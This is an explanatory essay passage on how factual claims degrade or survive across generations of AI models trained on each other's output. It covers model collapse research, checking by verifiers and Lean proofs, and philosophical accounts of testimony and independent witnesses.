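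The coin-toss formula doesn't describe this kind of drift, because it treats errors in both directions as equally likely. If "may" becomes "is" more often than the reverse, a long chain tends to end with a claim stated too confidently. Locke's complaint about old opinions then applies to the wording too, since a claim can sound more certain as its support weakens.

### How training loses rare claims

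A claim can also disappear between models because it is missing from the text used to train the next one. Losing rare claims this way is the first step in model collapse.

Suppose one document in a thousand mentions the flood, and a model learns that proportion perfectly. A second developer trains a model on 1,000 documents that the first model generated. Each document has a 99.9% chance of leaving out the flood, so the chance that all of them do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) gives the general formula (1 − π)ⁿ for the probability that an item with frequency π is missing from n samples. If the flood is missing, neither the second model nor any later one can learn about it from model-generated text alone.

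If the flood does get into the sample, it may appear only once, and the risk of losing it in the next generation is then 37% again. If it appears twice, the risk falls to about 14%. The overall chance that the flood has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

A larger sample makes this claim less likely to be lost. With 10,000 documents, the chance of missing it in one generation is less than one in 20,000. But a larger collection also contains rarer claims, and any claim that appears once on average still has a 37% chance of being left out. An event that only one local newspaper covered is likely to face that risk however large the collection is.

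Besides sampling, Xie and Hu list the limited range of patterns a model can represent and imperfect training as causes of loss. They add that text-generation settings that favour likely words remove rare material from the next training set.

Repeatedly fitting a bell curve shows how the remaining variety shrinks. Suppose someone fits a curve to 100 measurements, draws 100 new numbers from it, fits a second curve to those, and so on. The usual estimate of variance, a measure of spread, is slightly too low because it uses distances from the sample's own average, which lies in the middle of that sample. With n measurements, the estimate is on average (n − 1)/n of the true value. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) note this for the first fit in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. If each new sample replaces the last, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%,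 of the original. Correcting for this bias keeps the average right, but most runs still narrow because random changes multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original.

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that an idealised loop with no outside data eventually produces only one outcome. According to Xie and Hu, each outcome's chance of being the one that survives equals its original share, so something that made up a thousandth of the text has a one in a thousand chance of being all that remains. Borkar also shows that with even a little outside data, the loop stays centred on the truth in the long run, although its samples are noisier than real ones.

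The loss can be slow. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that forgetting takes a long time in simple cases when each generation draws many samples.

### Replacing human text or keeping it

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), a revised version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2024. They took OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, and trained it further on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each later generation started from the same pretrained model but learned from text that the previous generation had written. By the ninth generation, the output for a prompt about medieval church architecture was a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, performance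 fell only slightly. The newsletter article *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* also reports that 10% real data significantly curbed the decline.

Le repeated the experiment with different shares of fresh human text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts human text, started at 47. "Rare words" here are those outside the thousand most common.

| Fresh human text in each generation | Perplexity after ten generations | Rare words still in the training text |
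|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with another small model. Diversity fell almost to zero without real text, but a modest amount of real text kept training stable.

Le also tested simple models that only count sequences of words, using books by Darwin and Melville. Trained on their own output, these models lost about four in five rare words over twelve generations. A calculation based only on chance sampling predicted the share of rare words remaining at every stage to within three percentage points. This is strong evidence that the flood example describes the main cause of loss, at least in simple models. OPT-125m kept more than the calculation predicted, probably because every generation restarted from weights already trained on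 human text.

In these experiments, new model text replaced most or all of the old training text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead kept the original data and every later batch of model output, and their models did not collapse. For a simple prediction problem, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each batch replaces the last. If the batches accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first generation, because each new batch is a smaller part of the growing pool and its mistakes have less influence. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues draw the same contrast between replacing and accumulating data.

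Accumulation keeps the flood article in the pool, but a model may still repeat the article incorrectly. After ten equal batches, the original documents are a tenth of the text. If the other nine tenths contain several copies of a wrong time, the model may learn that time better than the correct one.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause collapse.

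Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors grow without limit over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows if a fixed share of that set doesn't follow the real distribution. "Collapse" in the second sense is much milder than a model filling a page with jackrabbits, because the error persists but doesn't get worse. If 1% of temperature readings come from a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high, the average will be a tenth of a degree too high however many readings anyone collects.

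Accumulation also works only under certain conditions. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that it can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided the model meets standard statistical assumptions. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly even with the original data still in the training set. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the quality of the first model, the share of real data and changes in sample size among the factors that determine whether training remains stable.

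### When collapse is avoidable

Turgeman and Tirer studied a case closer to web data. In their model, each round adds a batch of real and model-generated samples to everything collected so far, and no one can tell which samples are real. They model the data as a bell curve and prove exactly when the fitted curve approaches the true one.

Each round adds some real data, which can be measured as a fraction of the whole pool at that point. Collapse is avoidable if and only if the sum of these fractions over all rounds grows without limit. With equal batches, the batch in round t makes up roughly 1/t of the pool. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no limit, so even 1% is eventually enough. The real share of each batch can also shrink towards zero, but only very slowly. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the sum has a limit and some error always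 remains.

When less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the estimated average improves at the same rate as with real data alone, though from a worse starting point. Above half, it improves more slowly. To halve the squared error, a researcher needs 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%, which is unattainable in practice.

Estimates suggest that models write or edit between a third and a half of new English web pages. If those figures could be compared directly with the bell-curve result, collections of new pages would be near the point where progress slows but not past it. The comparison has a serious problem, though, because every real sample from a bell curve gives information about the same average, while a page that a person wrote about football contains no information about the flood. New human text can keep a model's general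 knowledge accurate even while claims that no one writes about any more disappear.

### Whether facts fail before fluency

It is harder to notice that a model has lost some of its facts if it still writes good sentences. Keisha and colleagues tested for this kind of loss in Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. They trained it for up to 14 generations on text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic, and asked it 500 questions on subjects such as geography and world religions. Its factual accuracy fell while its answers still had the right form. The decline came early with fully synthetic text, which eventually made the model incoherent, and later with smaller shares of synthetic text.

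One question was about what had united two groups in ancient India. With 50% synthetic text in its training data, the model gave the right answer in generation four with a probability of 88%, and a wrong answer in generation eleven with a probability of 98%, so its confidence did not indicate which answer was right. The original model had also got this question wrong, which shows how noisy results on single questions are. The study tested only one small model, and the timing may differ in larger ones.

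Measures of general quality can miss other kinds of damage. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that differences in how models treated demographic groups grew during repeated training on synthetic text, even while perplexity improved.

Counting how often a subject appears can also mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026), image models learned repeatedly from a mixture of real clothing pictures and their own output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had added random changes to some of the generated images, which pushed other items into the "bag" category and scattered the typical bags away from its centre. The overall share of bags therefore did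 not reflect the loss of typical ones.

Those training sets had only 128 images, but something similar could happen with text. The number of pages about floods could stay the same while generic details replaced those of particular floods. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, found that fine structure also fades before coarse structure in diffusion models, which make images by removing noise. This happens even if the model learns perfectly, because it stops just before removing all the noise, and the blur builds up over the rounds of training.

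Le ran the most direct test of individual facts. He invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and wrote training text that mentioned some of them hundreds of times and others about once. Each generation of OPT-125m was trained on 30% fresh text and 70% text generated by the previous model. Later generations named the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% for models trained only on fresh text.

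Le then had people move between cities. When each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, 12% of answers were right and another 8% named a city where the person used to live. Models that kept their predecessors' weights gave more correct answers. They got 65% right when nobody moved, and when people did move, 28% of their answers were right and 21% were out of date. A chain can therefore reproduce a report perfectly and still end in a false belief, as it would if Hume's printers accurately copied a drug dose that had since changed.

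### When people ask a model instead of finding out

These experiments assume that someone keeps supplying human text. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Andrew Peterson considers what happens if people start relying on AI because it is cheaper. In his simulation, people can pay full price to learn from the whole range of knowledge on a subject, or pay less for AI answers that leave out unusual views. Public knowledge depends on what people have recently chosen to learn. In the default version, a 20% discount on AI answers leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount.

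The result depends on the assumption that AI answers leave out the extremes. A model that made obscure material easier to find could have the opposite effect. If the assumption holds, human text may become narrower even when no model trains on another model's output, because people write about what they learn from AI answers.

Le connects this choice to the training loop. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it out for oneself takes effort worth 0.3, while asking a model takes none. People switch to asking as long as the model is right more than 70% of the time. As more people switch, more of what they write is copied from the model, and the next model becomes less accurate. This settles when the model is right 70% of the time, and people are then no better off on average than they were without it. The average person gains if some people can find things out with less effort than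 others. Easier ways of checking answers also help. No one has tested these predictions on real users, but they suggest that the supply of human reports could shrink because models are useful.

### How closely real training resembles these experiments

Pure replacement is the least realistic setup, because developers have no reason to throw away their human text and train a general-purpose model only on its predecessor's output. Most of Trinity Large's synthetic text came from models that were given real web pages to rewrite. The translation and paraphrasing experiments are a better guide to such data than the jackrabbit example is, and one rewrite does far less damage than a hundred.

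Accumulation is closer to what developers do. They can still use Common Crawl's snapshots from before chatbots. But they select and filter what they use, and filters that favour typical text can remove rare claims faster. Developers who want current facts also have to rely on new pages, where more of the text comes from models.

Fresh text keeps most chains short, and a formula that Khelifa and colleagues derived for image models gives a rough estimate of their length. If two thirds of each generation's data is fresh, a model's output has gone through an average of 1.5 rounds of generation. If only a tenth is fresh, the average is ten. Applying the yes-or-no formula with r = 0.95 to the spread of chain lengths gives an accuracy of about 93% in the first case and 74% in the second. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows r for web text and it surely varies with the kind of claim.

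Models show no sign of general collapse so far. Turgeman and Tirer start by observing that models have kept improving dramatically while much of their training data has remained uncurated. This is good evidence about subjects that many people write about, but weak evidence about a flood that one newspaper reported, because almost no test would include a question about it.

For a claim like that, a missing document is probably more dangerous than a long chain of small errors. If the newspaper closes its website, a developer who uses only new snapshots may find just the tourism page, which gives the time as "4 a.m." and leaves out the woman who said "a little after four".

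## Can a later link know more than an earlier one?

If each link in a chain only copies the one before it, the chain can at best preserve what the first speaker knew. But some models do better than the models they learned from, and mathematicians now accept a famous theorem because of a proof too long for anyone to read. Before language models existed, philosophers were already asking a version of this question, which is whether a hearer can learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it.

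### Passing knowledge on or creating it

On the transmission view, testimony can pass knowledge on but can't create it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the view into two claims. If a speaker knows something, a hearer who believes it on the speaker's word and has no unanswered reason to doubt it comes to know it too. And a hearer can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it.

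Supporters compare testimony with memory. A driver who never noticed where she left her car can't come to know it the next day by remembering. Likewise, they argue, a listener can't come to know something from the word of a speaker who doesn't know it. Lackey denies that memory is limited in this way, and other critics doubt that testimony and memory are so alike.

Lackey argues against the first claim with the example of Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, and Quinn believes him. Quinn would have believed this even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was joking, so Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know it, although Kevin does.

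The second claim is more disputed. Lackey's main example against it is Stella, a creationist who teaches biology. She has read the textbooks on evolution and doesn't believe them, but she teaches her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. They seem to know it, although Stella doesn't, because knowing something requires believing it.

A transmission theorist can reply that the children's knowledge comes from the biologists behind the textbooks, and that Stella merely relays it. This reply weakens the second claim to require only that someone earlier in the chain knows, not necessarily the last speaker. The weaker claim suits chains of models and fits Burge's account of how the student could know the time of the flood.

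Lackey's persistent believer is harder to explain this way, because she is the first link. An eye doctor tells Persia that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and tells her friend Fred. The doctor's warning is a defeater for Persia, so she isn't justified in believing that she saw a badger. Fred has never heard the warning and has good reason to trust her, so he seems to learn something she doesn't know.

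One reply is that Persia does know, since her eyes are working and she is only being unreasonable. This reply separates knowledge from justification more sharply than many philosophers would like. Another reply is that Fred doesn't know either, because he would have to give up his belief if he heard about the drops. But then people could lack a great deal of knowledge because of misleading evidence they have never come across. Robert Audi takes a middle position, that testimony can create justification but can only transmit knowledge. The cases do seem to refute the second claim in its original form, but they leave room for weaker versions.

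Fred is better off than Persia because he never received a warning that happened to be wrong. A student who misses a newspaper's correction is probably worse off for it, because a correction is more likely to be right than the article it corrects.

Stella's class and Fred receive only information that was already present earlier in the chain. The biologists knew about *Homo erectus*, and Persia saw the badger. For a later link to know more about the world than every earlier one, new information has to enter the chain along the way.

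### What a check adds

A hearer can add information by combining reports. If a newspaper reports that a wall fell at 4 a.m. and an almanac puts sunrise at 5:40 a.m., a reader can work out that the wall fell in the dark, even if neither source mentions this. A test, measurement or proof can add more, because its result may depend on the facts in a way that the report doesn't.

Information theory gives a simple expression for the gain. Let X be the event, Z the report and C the result of a check. Then:

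I(X; Z, C) = I(X; Z) + I(X; C | Z)

The left side is the information the report and the check together give about the event. The last term is the information the check adds for someone who already has the report. It is never negative, and it is zero if the check only repeats the report.

Suppose 80% of a model's claims are right, and a test passes 95% of the right claims and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 760 right ones and 20 wrong ones will pass. A claim that passes therefore has a 97% chance of being right, even though the model that made it could not tell its right claims from its wrong ones.

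### Training on answers that someone has checked

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested whether checking one model's answers could make them useful for training another. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to find the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, numbers that a standard calculation can produce exactly. They counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the true values. The model could often produce a right answer but not pick it out. Its first answer was right 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19% of the time.

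Feng and colleagues then trained new models on up to 10 million of the first model's answers. Without any checking, the new model did worse than the first, which the researchers define as collapse. When a perfect verifier discarded every wrong answer, accuracy nearly doubled.

Imperfect verifiers also helped. Feng and colleagues tested some that kept all the right answers and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new models outperformed the first one once the verifier rejected a little under half of the wrong answers.

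For an idealised task with two possible answers and unlimited data, they proved where the turning point lies. Let φ be the share of right answers that the verifier keeps and ψ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. The new model becomes perfectly accurate if the first model's error rate is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the opposite of the truth if the error rate is above it. This is the point at which wrong answers begin to outnumber right ones in the selected data. With no verifier it is 50%, and with the 95% and 10% of the earlier example it is about 90%. The eigenvalue task was more forgiving. At its turning point, the training data still had about two wrong answers for each right one. Wrong eigenvalues can be wrong in many different ways, which may be why they did less damage, and a model that is right 20% of the time is not hard to beat.

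The perfect verifier compared each answer with the true eigenvalues, so the new information came from the standard calculation. It is less clear what could supply new information for ordinary text. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama-2 summarise news articles and kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with professionally written ones. A model trained on these outscored one trained on the full set of professional summaries. But this verifier needed the professional summaries, and it measured shared words, so a summary could score well even if it gave the wrong time.

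### Gains without a check

Developers often train on rewritten text that no one has checked, and this can help too. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on web pages, model-written text and mixtures of the two. They measured how well each model predicted unseen text. With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same score five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased pages alone were no faster than web text.

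Textbook-style documents, which a model wrote from outlines rather than full pages, were notably worse when used alone. A mixture containing one third textbook-style documents overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture containing two thirds fell behind plain web text.

The gain from rephrasing probably has little to do with new facts. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, so a model that rewrote them in clear English also cleaned them up. Using a rewriter with more than about 8 billion weights didn't reliably produce better training text, which suggests that the rewriter's own knowledge contributed little. If the tourism page had been in the collection, the rephrased version would have been easier to learn from but no more accurate about the flood. The study covers only one round of training on model output.

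More surprisingly, a student trained by distillation can outperform its teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 8 billion weights that averaged 76.1% on six mathematics tests, while its teacher, with 30 billion weights, averaged 73.8%.

The student in this method writes its own solutions, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. In the usual version, the student's weights change most where the two models disagree most. Fang and colleagues found that, in one pair of models, disagreement was 3.5 times as large for style, such as headings and stock phrases, as for the mathematics. They therefore set the size of each change by how far the student had already moved from its own earlier, less trained version, and used the teacher only to decide whether to keep the change.

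This makes the teacher more like an examiner than a witness. Much of what the training strengthened came from the student's own earlier training, so the student didn't get more from the teacher than the teacher could provide. The method has limits, since a student with 1.7 billion weights and the same teacher improved from 25% to 53%, far below the teacher's score.

A student can also score higher than its teacher by giving less varied answers. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) studied models that generate text and images by diffusion, and suggests that students may beat their teachers because they favour the most likely outputs. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives various wrong answers otherwise. A student that always gives the teacher's most common answer will be right every time. But if the teacher's most common answer to a question is wrong, the student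 will never give the correct answer that the teacher sometimes gave. Such a student can do better on well-known subjects while losing what little its teacher had learned about one town's flood.

### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case of a check that adds knowledge. Writing a proof that a computer can check used to take great effort. Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's models wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

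The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that all the non-trivial zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers lie on a single line. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that on 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. The announcement came with a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper.

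The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. This variety matters because Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof pass. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

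People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. The post also found that for around 38 of 290 recent OpenAI results published with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. A reader who heard only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could believe a theorem that no computer had checked.

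The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was safer in this respect. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had also examined it.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, one of the people who checked the proof, reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended on only three standard axioms. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but the checkers follow fixed rules and don't consult Claude, so the results don't depend on Claude vouching for itself. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the checks again.

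The people who ran the checkers therefore learned the theorem by checking it, without having to take anyone's word, and could then pass it on to everyone else by testimony. This doesn't contradict the transmission view, which concerns only what people learn from testimony.

This case is more awkward for the related inheritance view, according to which a hearer's belief rests on whatever evidence the speaker has. In David Owens's example, a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend, whose belief then rests on the mathematician's reasoning. Someone who reads the Lean communities' certification can inherit good evidence that the proof works, but not a person's grasp of why the hypothesis is true. In the certification, the Lean communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas.

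### Inherited and live correction

No program can check the time of the flood in this way. A proof contains everything needed to check it, so a check next year will be as good as one today. The flood happened once, and we can confirm its time only from traces that people or instruments happened to leave. If the river gauge wasn't running that night, more computing can't supply the missing reading.

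Brett Reynolds, in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes inherited correction, where the effects of people's past corrections survive in a model's training, from live correction, where a newly discovered mistake can still change the model's answer. If the newspaper corrected its article before the model was trained, the model may give the corrected time. A later correction can't affect an answer the model gives from its weights alone.

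Inherited corrections are useful only if the people who made them were aiming at the truth. The owner of the tourism site might have rewritten the page many times to attract more visitors. A model that learned from the page would inherit those revisions but would be no more likely to get the time right.

What a model learns by training against a checker also counts as inherited. During training, the checker can catch wrong answers and change the weights. Afterward, the model keeps what it learned but no longer has the checker. In Reynolds's example, a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't verify today's figure. Likewise, Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue models could get the next matrix wrong with no checker to catch the error.

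For a system to detect and repair its own mistakes, Reynolds argues, five conditions must hold together:

- information about the facts reaches the system;
- the system can notice a mismatch with its answer;
- the check doesn't just repeat the error in the answer;
- the mismatch is specific enough to show what needs changing;
- the system can improve the answer in time.

A model writing a proof with Lean attached can meet all five. Lean rejects a faulty step and reports where the problem is, so the model can rewrite that step and try again. This check doesn't need outside facts, since the proof and the rules of logic are enough. By contrast, a model without these tools whose training ended before 20 November 2026 will probably call the Riemann hypothesis unproved, however much mathematics it learned.

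The flood example can meet the conditions only in part. Suppose the student's chatbot can search the newspaper's archive and the river gauge's log. It can now get information about the night, and the gauge doesn't depend on the woman's report. But if the log shows the water dropping at 4:40, the chatbot can't tell from that alone whether the woman's clock was slow or the gauge's was fast. Even if it finds out and corrects itself, its weights don't change, so the next person to ask may get the old answer unless the system searches again.

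The distinction explains well why search helps with some questions and not others, though it consists partly of predictions. Reynolds expects access to records to help much more with questions that records can answer than with those that need a fresh measurement, and proposes experiments to test this. Reynolds acknowledges that an account based only on how much relevant information a system has would predict a similar pattern.

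### When the checker is another model

Developers often use a second model as the checker because they have nothing like Lean for most claims. The check's value depends on how often it catches the first model's errors. Suppose the second model passes 95% of right claims, as the test in the earlier example did, but has learned the same errors as the first and so passes 90% of wrong ones. If 800 of 1,000 claims are right, 760 right ones and 180 wrong ones pass. A claim that passes has an 81% chance of being right, up from 80% before the check, but a reader who sees that it passed may trust it much more.

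The checker's general accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Reynolds therefore suggests measuring how often the checker repeats the error when the first model is wrong, and how often it rejects good answers. Two models from the same family may be more likely to share errors, but models from different companies can also share them if they learn from the same mistaken page.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better checker. In the news experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-3 select from Llama-2's summaries. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful for training as random ones. It selected the summaries it found most probable, and probability turned out to be a poor guide to their value as training data. Shared errors don't seem to explain the result. Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own summaries in the same way. Feng and colleagues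 attribute this partly to its choosing easy examples and partly to the additional news articles, which contained material it hadn't trained on.

For the flood, access to evidence would matter more than the checker's ability. A very capable model that had learned the time from the tourism page would approve "4 a.m." whether or not the woman's clock had stopped. A weaker model, or even the one that gave the answer, could catch the mistake if it had the gauge's log.

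## Do many models saying the same thing count as many witnesses?

When three human witnesses agree, their claim is usually more credible, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake independently. But if they all got the story from the same source, they could all be repeating its mistake. The same problem arises when a student who has no river gauge to consult asks three chatbots when the flood happened. If all three give 4 a.m., the answer looks much better supported than it would coming from only one, but all three may have drawn on the same source.

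### What a second witness is worth

Suppose the student starts out thinking the claim that the wall failed before sunrise is as likely to be true as false. Each source answers such questions correctly 80% of the time, so it is four times as likely to answer "yes" if the claim is true (0.8) as if it is false (0.2). One "yes" therefore moves the odds from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

If the sources make their mistakes independently, each further "yes" multiplies the odds by four. Two give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%, and three give 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. But if the second and third sources copied the first, they would have answered "yes" whether or not the wall failed before sunrise. The odds then stay at 4 to 1, and three reports leave the student at 80%, the same as one.

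Many real sources fall between full copying and full independence. Suppose that half the time the second source copies the first, and otherwise it finds out for itself. When the first has answered "yes", the second will agree with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Its "yes" multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The two reports together then give odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%, compared with 94% for two independent reports.

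Sources can agree often without copying. Two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, mostly because both are right. Sources are independent in the relevant sense if, once we know whether a claim is true, knowing one source's answer doesn't help us predict the other's. The best evidence of dependence is therefore how often sources are wrong together.

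### Followers who add nothing

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. The novice could count how many other experts take each side, but some of them may be like a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

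Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim, X the guru and Y a follower. The strength of the evidence that both believe H is the product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

The first ratio measures how strongly the guru's belief alone supports H, and the second measures how much support the follower's belief adds. A blind follower always agrees with the guru, so both probabilities in the second ratio are 1 and the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

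If X makes a claim and Y agrees, Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. This can happen if Y saw the event separately, or listened to X's reasons and looked for flaws in them. A few independent experts can therefore provide stronger evidence than a crowd of followers. Goldman doesn't think a novice should favour creationists over evolutionary scientists, even if there were more creationists.

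The argument is awkward for anyone who thinks every opinion deserves some belief by default, since more opinions would then seem to deserve more belief. An anti-reductionist can reply that a default right to believe each chatbot doesn't determine how much a third one adds to the first two. But the student would still need a view on whether the three are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that people may presume independence until they have evidence against it. Goldman answered that experts in the same field very often share influences, directly or indirectly. His answer is even stronger for language models, because many developers train on snapshots of the same web.

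In the flood example, a model that learned the time only from the tourism page is a non-discriminating reflector of that page.

### When a follower's judgement counts

David Coady (not the C.A.J. Coady who raised the problem of circular checks) thinks Goldman's principle is not true in general. His *When experts disagree* (2007) accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but defends it with qualifications. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his main objection using the example of a weather forecaster in Porto Alegre. People who repeat her forecast may know little about the weather but a good deal about her record, so their trust in her is evidence that she is reliable.

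For example, suppose a listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or useless, and right half the time. Her forecast of a cold day then has a 70% chance of being right. The listener now meets someone who repeats the forecast. This person would repeat 80% of a good forecaster's forecasts but only 20% of a useless one's. The repetition therefore raises the chance that she is good from 50% to 80%, and the chance of a cold day from 70% to 82%.

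Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013, which Barnett illustrates in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. For Lackey, whether Chad's agreement adds support for Beth's answer would depend on how he came to copy her. If he considered whether Beth was good at logic, or checked her answer against what he knew, his agreement adds support even though he got the answer from her. If he only parroted her, it adds none, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality and sees no need for a special principle about dependence.

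A second source that checks the first can provide better evidence than one that copies half the time and answers independently otherwise. If Beth is right 80% of the time and Chad catches half of her mistakes without spoiling any right answers, they will share a right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. So when they agree, their answer has an 89% chance of being right, compared with 86% when the second source copies half the time.

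Barnett agrees that such judgement counts but argues that Lackey still needs a principle about dependence. In his example, millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. If they all judge a chicken to be male, the chance that it is male is still 90%, the same as if one person had looked. Nobody has copied anyone or been irrational, but their verdicts count as one because anyone who knew the method and heard one verdict could have predicted the rest.

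Predictability also explains why a follower's judgement can matter. Nobody knew in advance whether Chad would trust Beth, so his decision to copy her provides new information. Coady's follower passes Goldman's test because, on the figures above, he would repeat about 59% of the forecaster's correct forecasts but only 30% of her wrong ones. The remaining dispute is mostly about who counts as a mere follower.

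A reliable source can still be redundant. Barnett imagines Chad tossing a coin to decide whether to copy Anna or Beth, who are each right 90% of the time. Chad is also right 90% of the time, but his answer adds no evidence for someone who has already seen theirs. Similarly, a chatbot that accurately summarises three web pages can be very useful to someone who hasn't read them, but it isn't a fourth source for someone who has.

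A model could have something like Chad's critical judgement if training made it less likely to repeat claims that conflict with the rest of its training text. For instance, it might not repeat a page that dated the flood to 31 February. That would help little with the time of the flood, because "4 a.m." is as plausible as "5 a.m." and nothing else in the training text contradicts it.

### One source behind many reports

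Intelligence agencies and journalists had trouble with circular sourcing long before language models existed. In circular sourcing, several apparent confirmations all come from one source or from each other. In 2001 the Italian military intelligence agency, SISMI, released forged documents that seemed to show Saddam Hussein trying to buy yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium, from Niger. Other agencies referred to the documents when they briefed their governments. An official who read several of these briefings could easily conclude that each agency had discovered the deal independently. In 2006 an unnamed American intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that people hadn't realised it was "the same bad information coming in different doors."

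If three agencies had each been 80% reliable, an official who started from even odds and treated them as independent would have been 98.5% confident. The forged documents justified at most 80% confidence, and they stopped being evidence once someone exposed the forgery.

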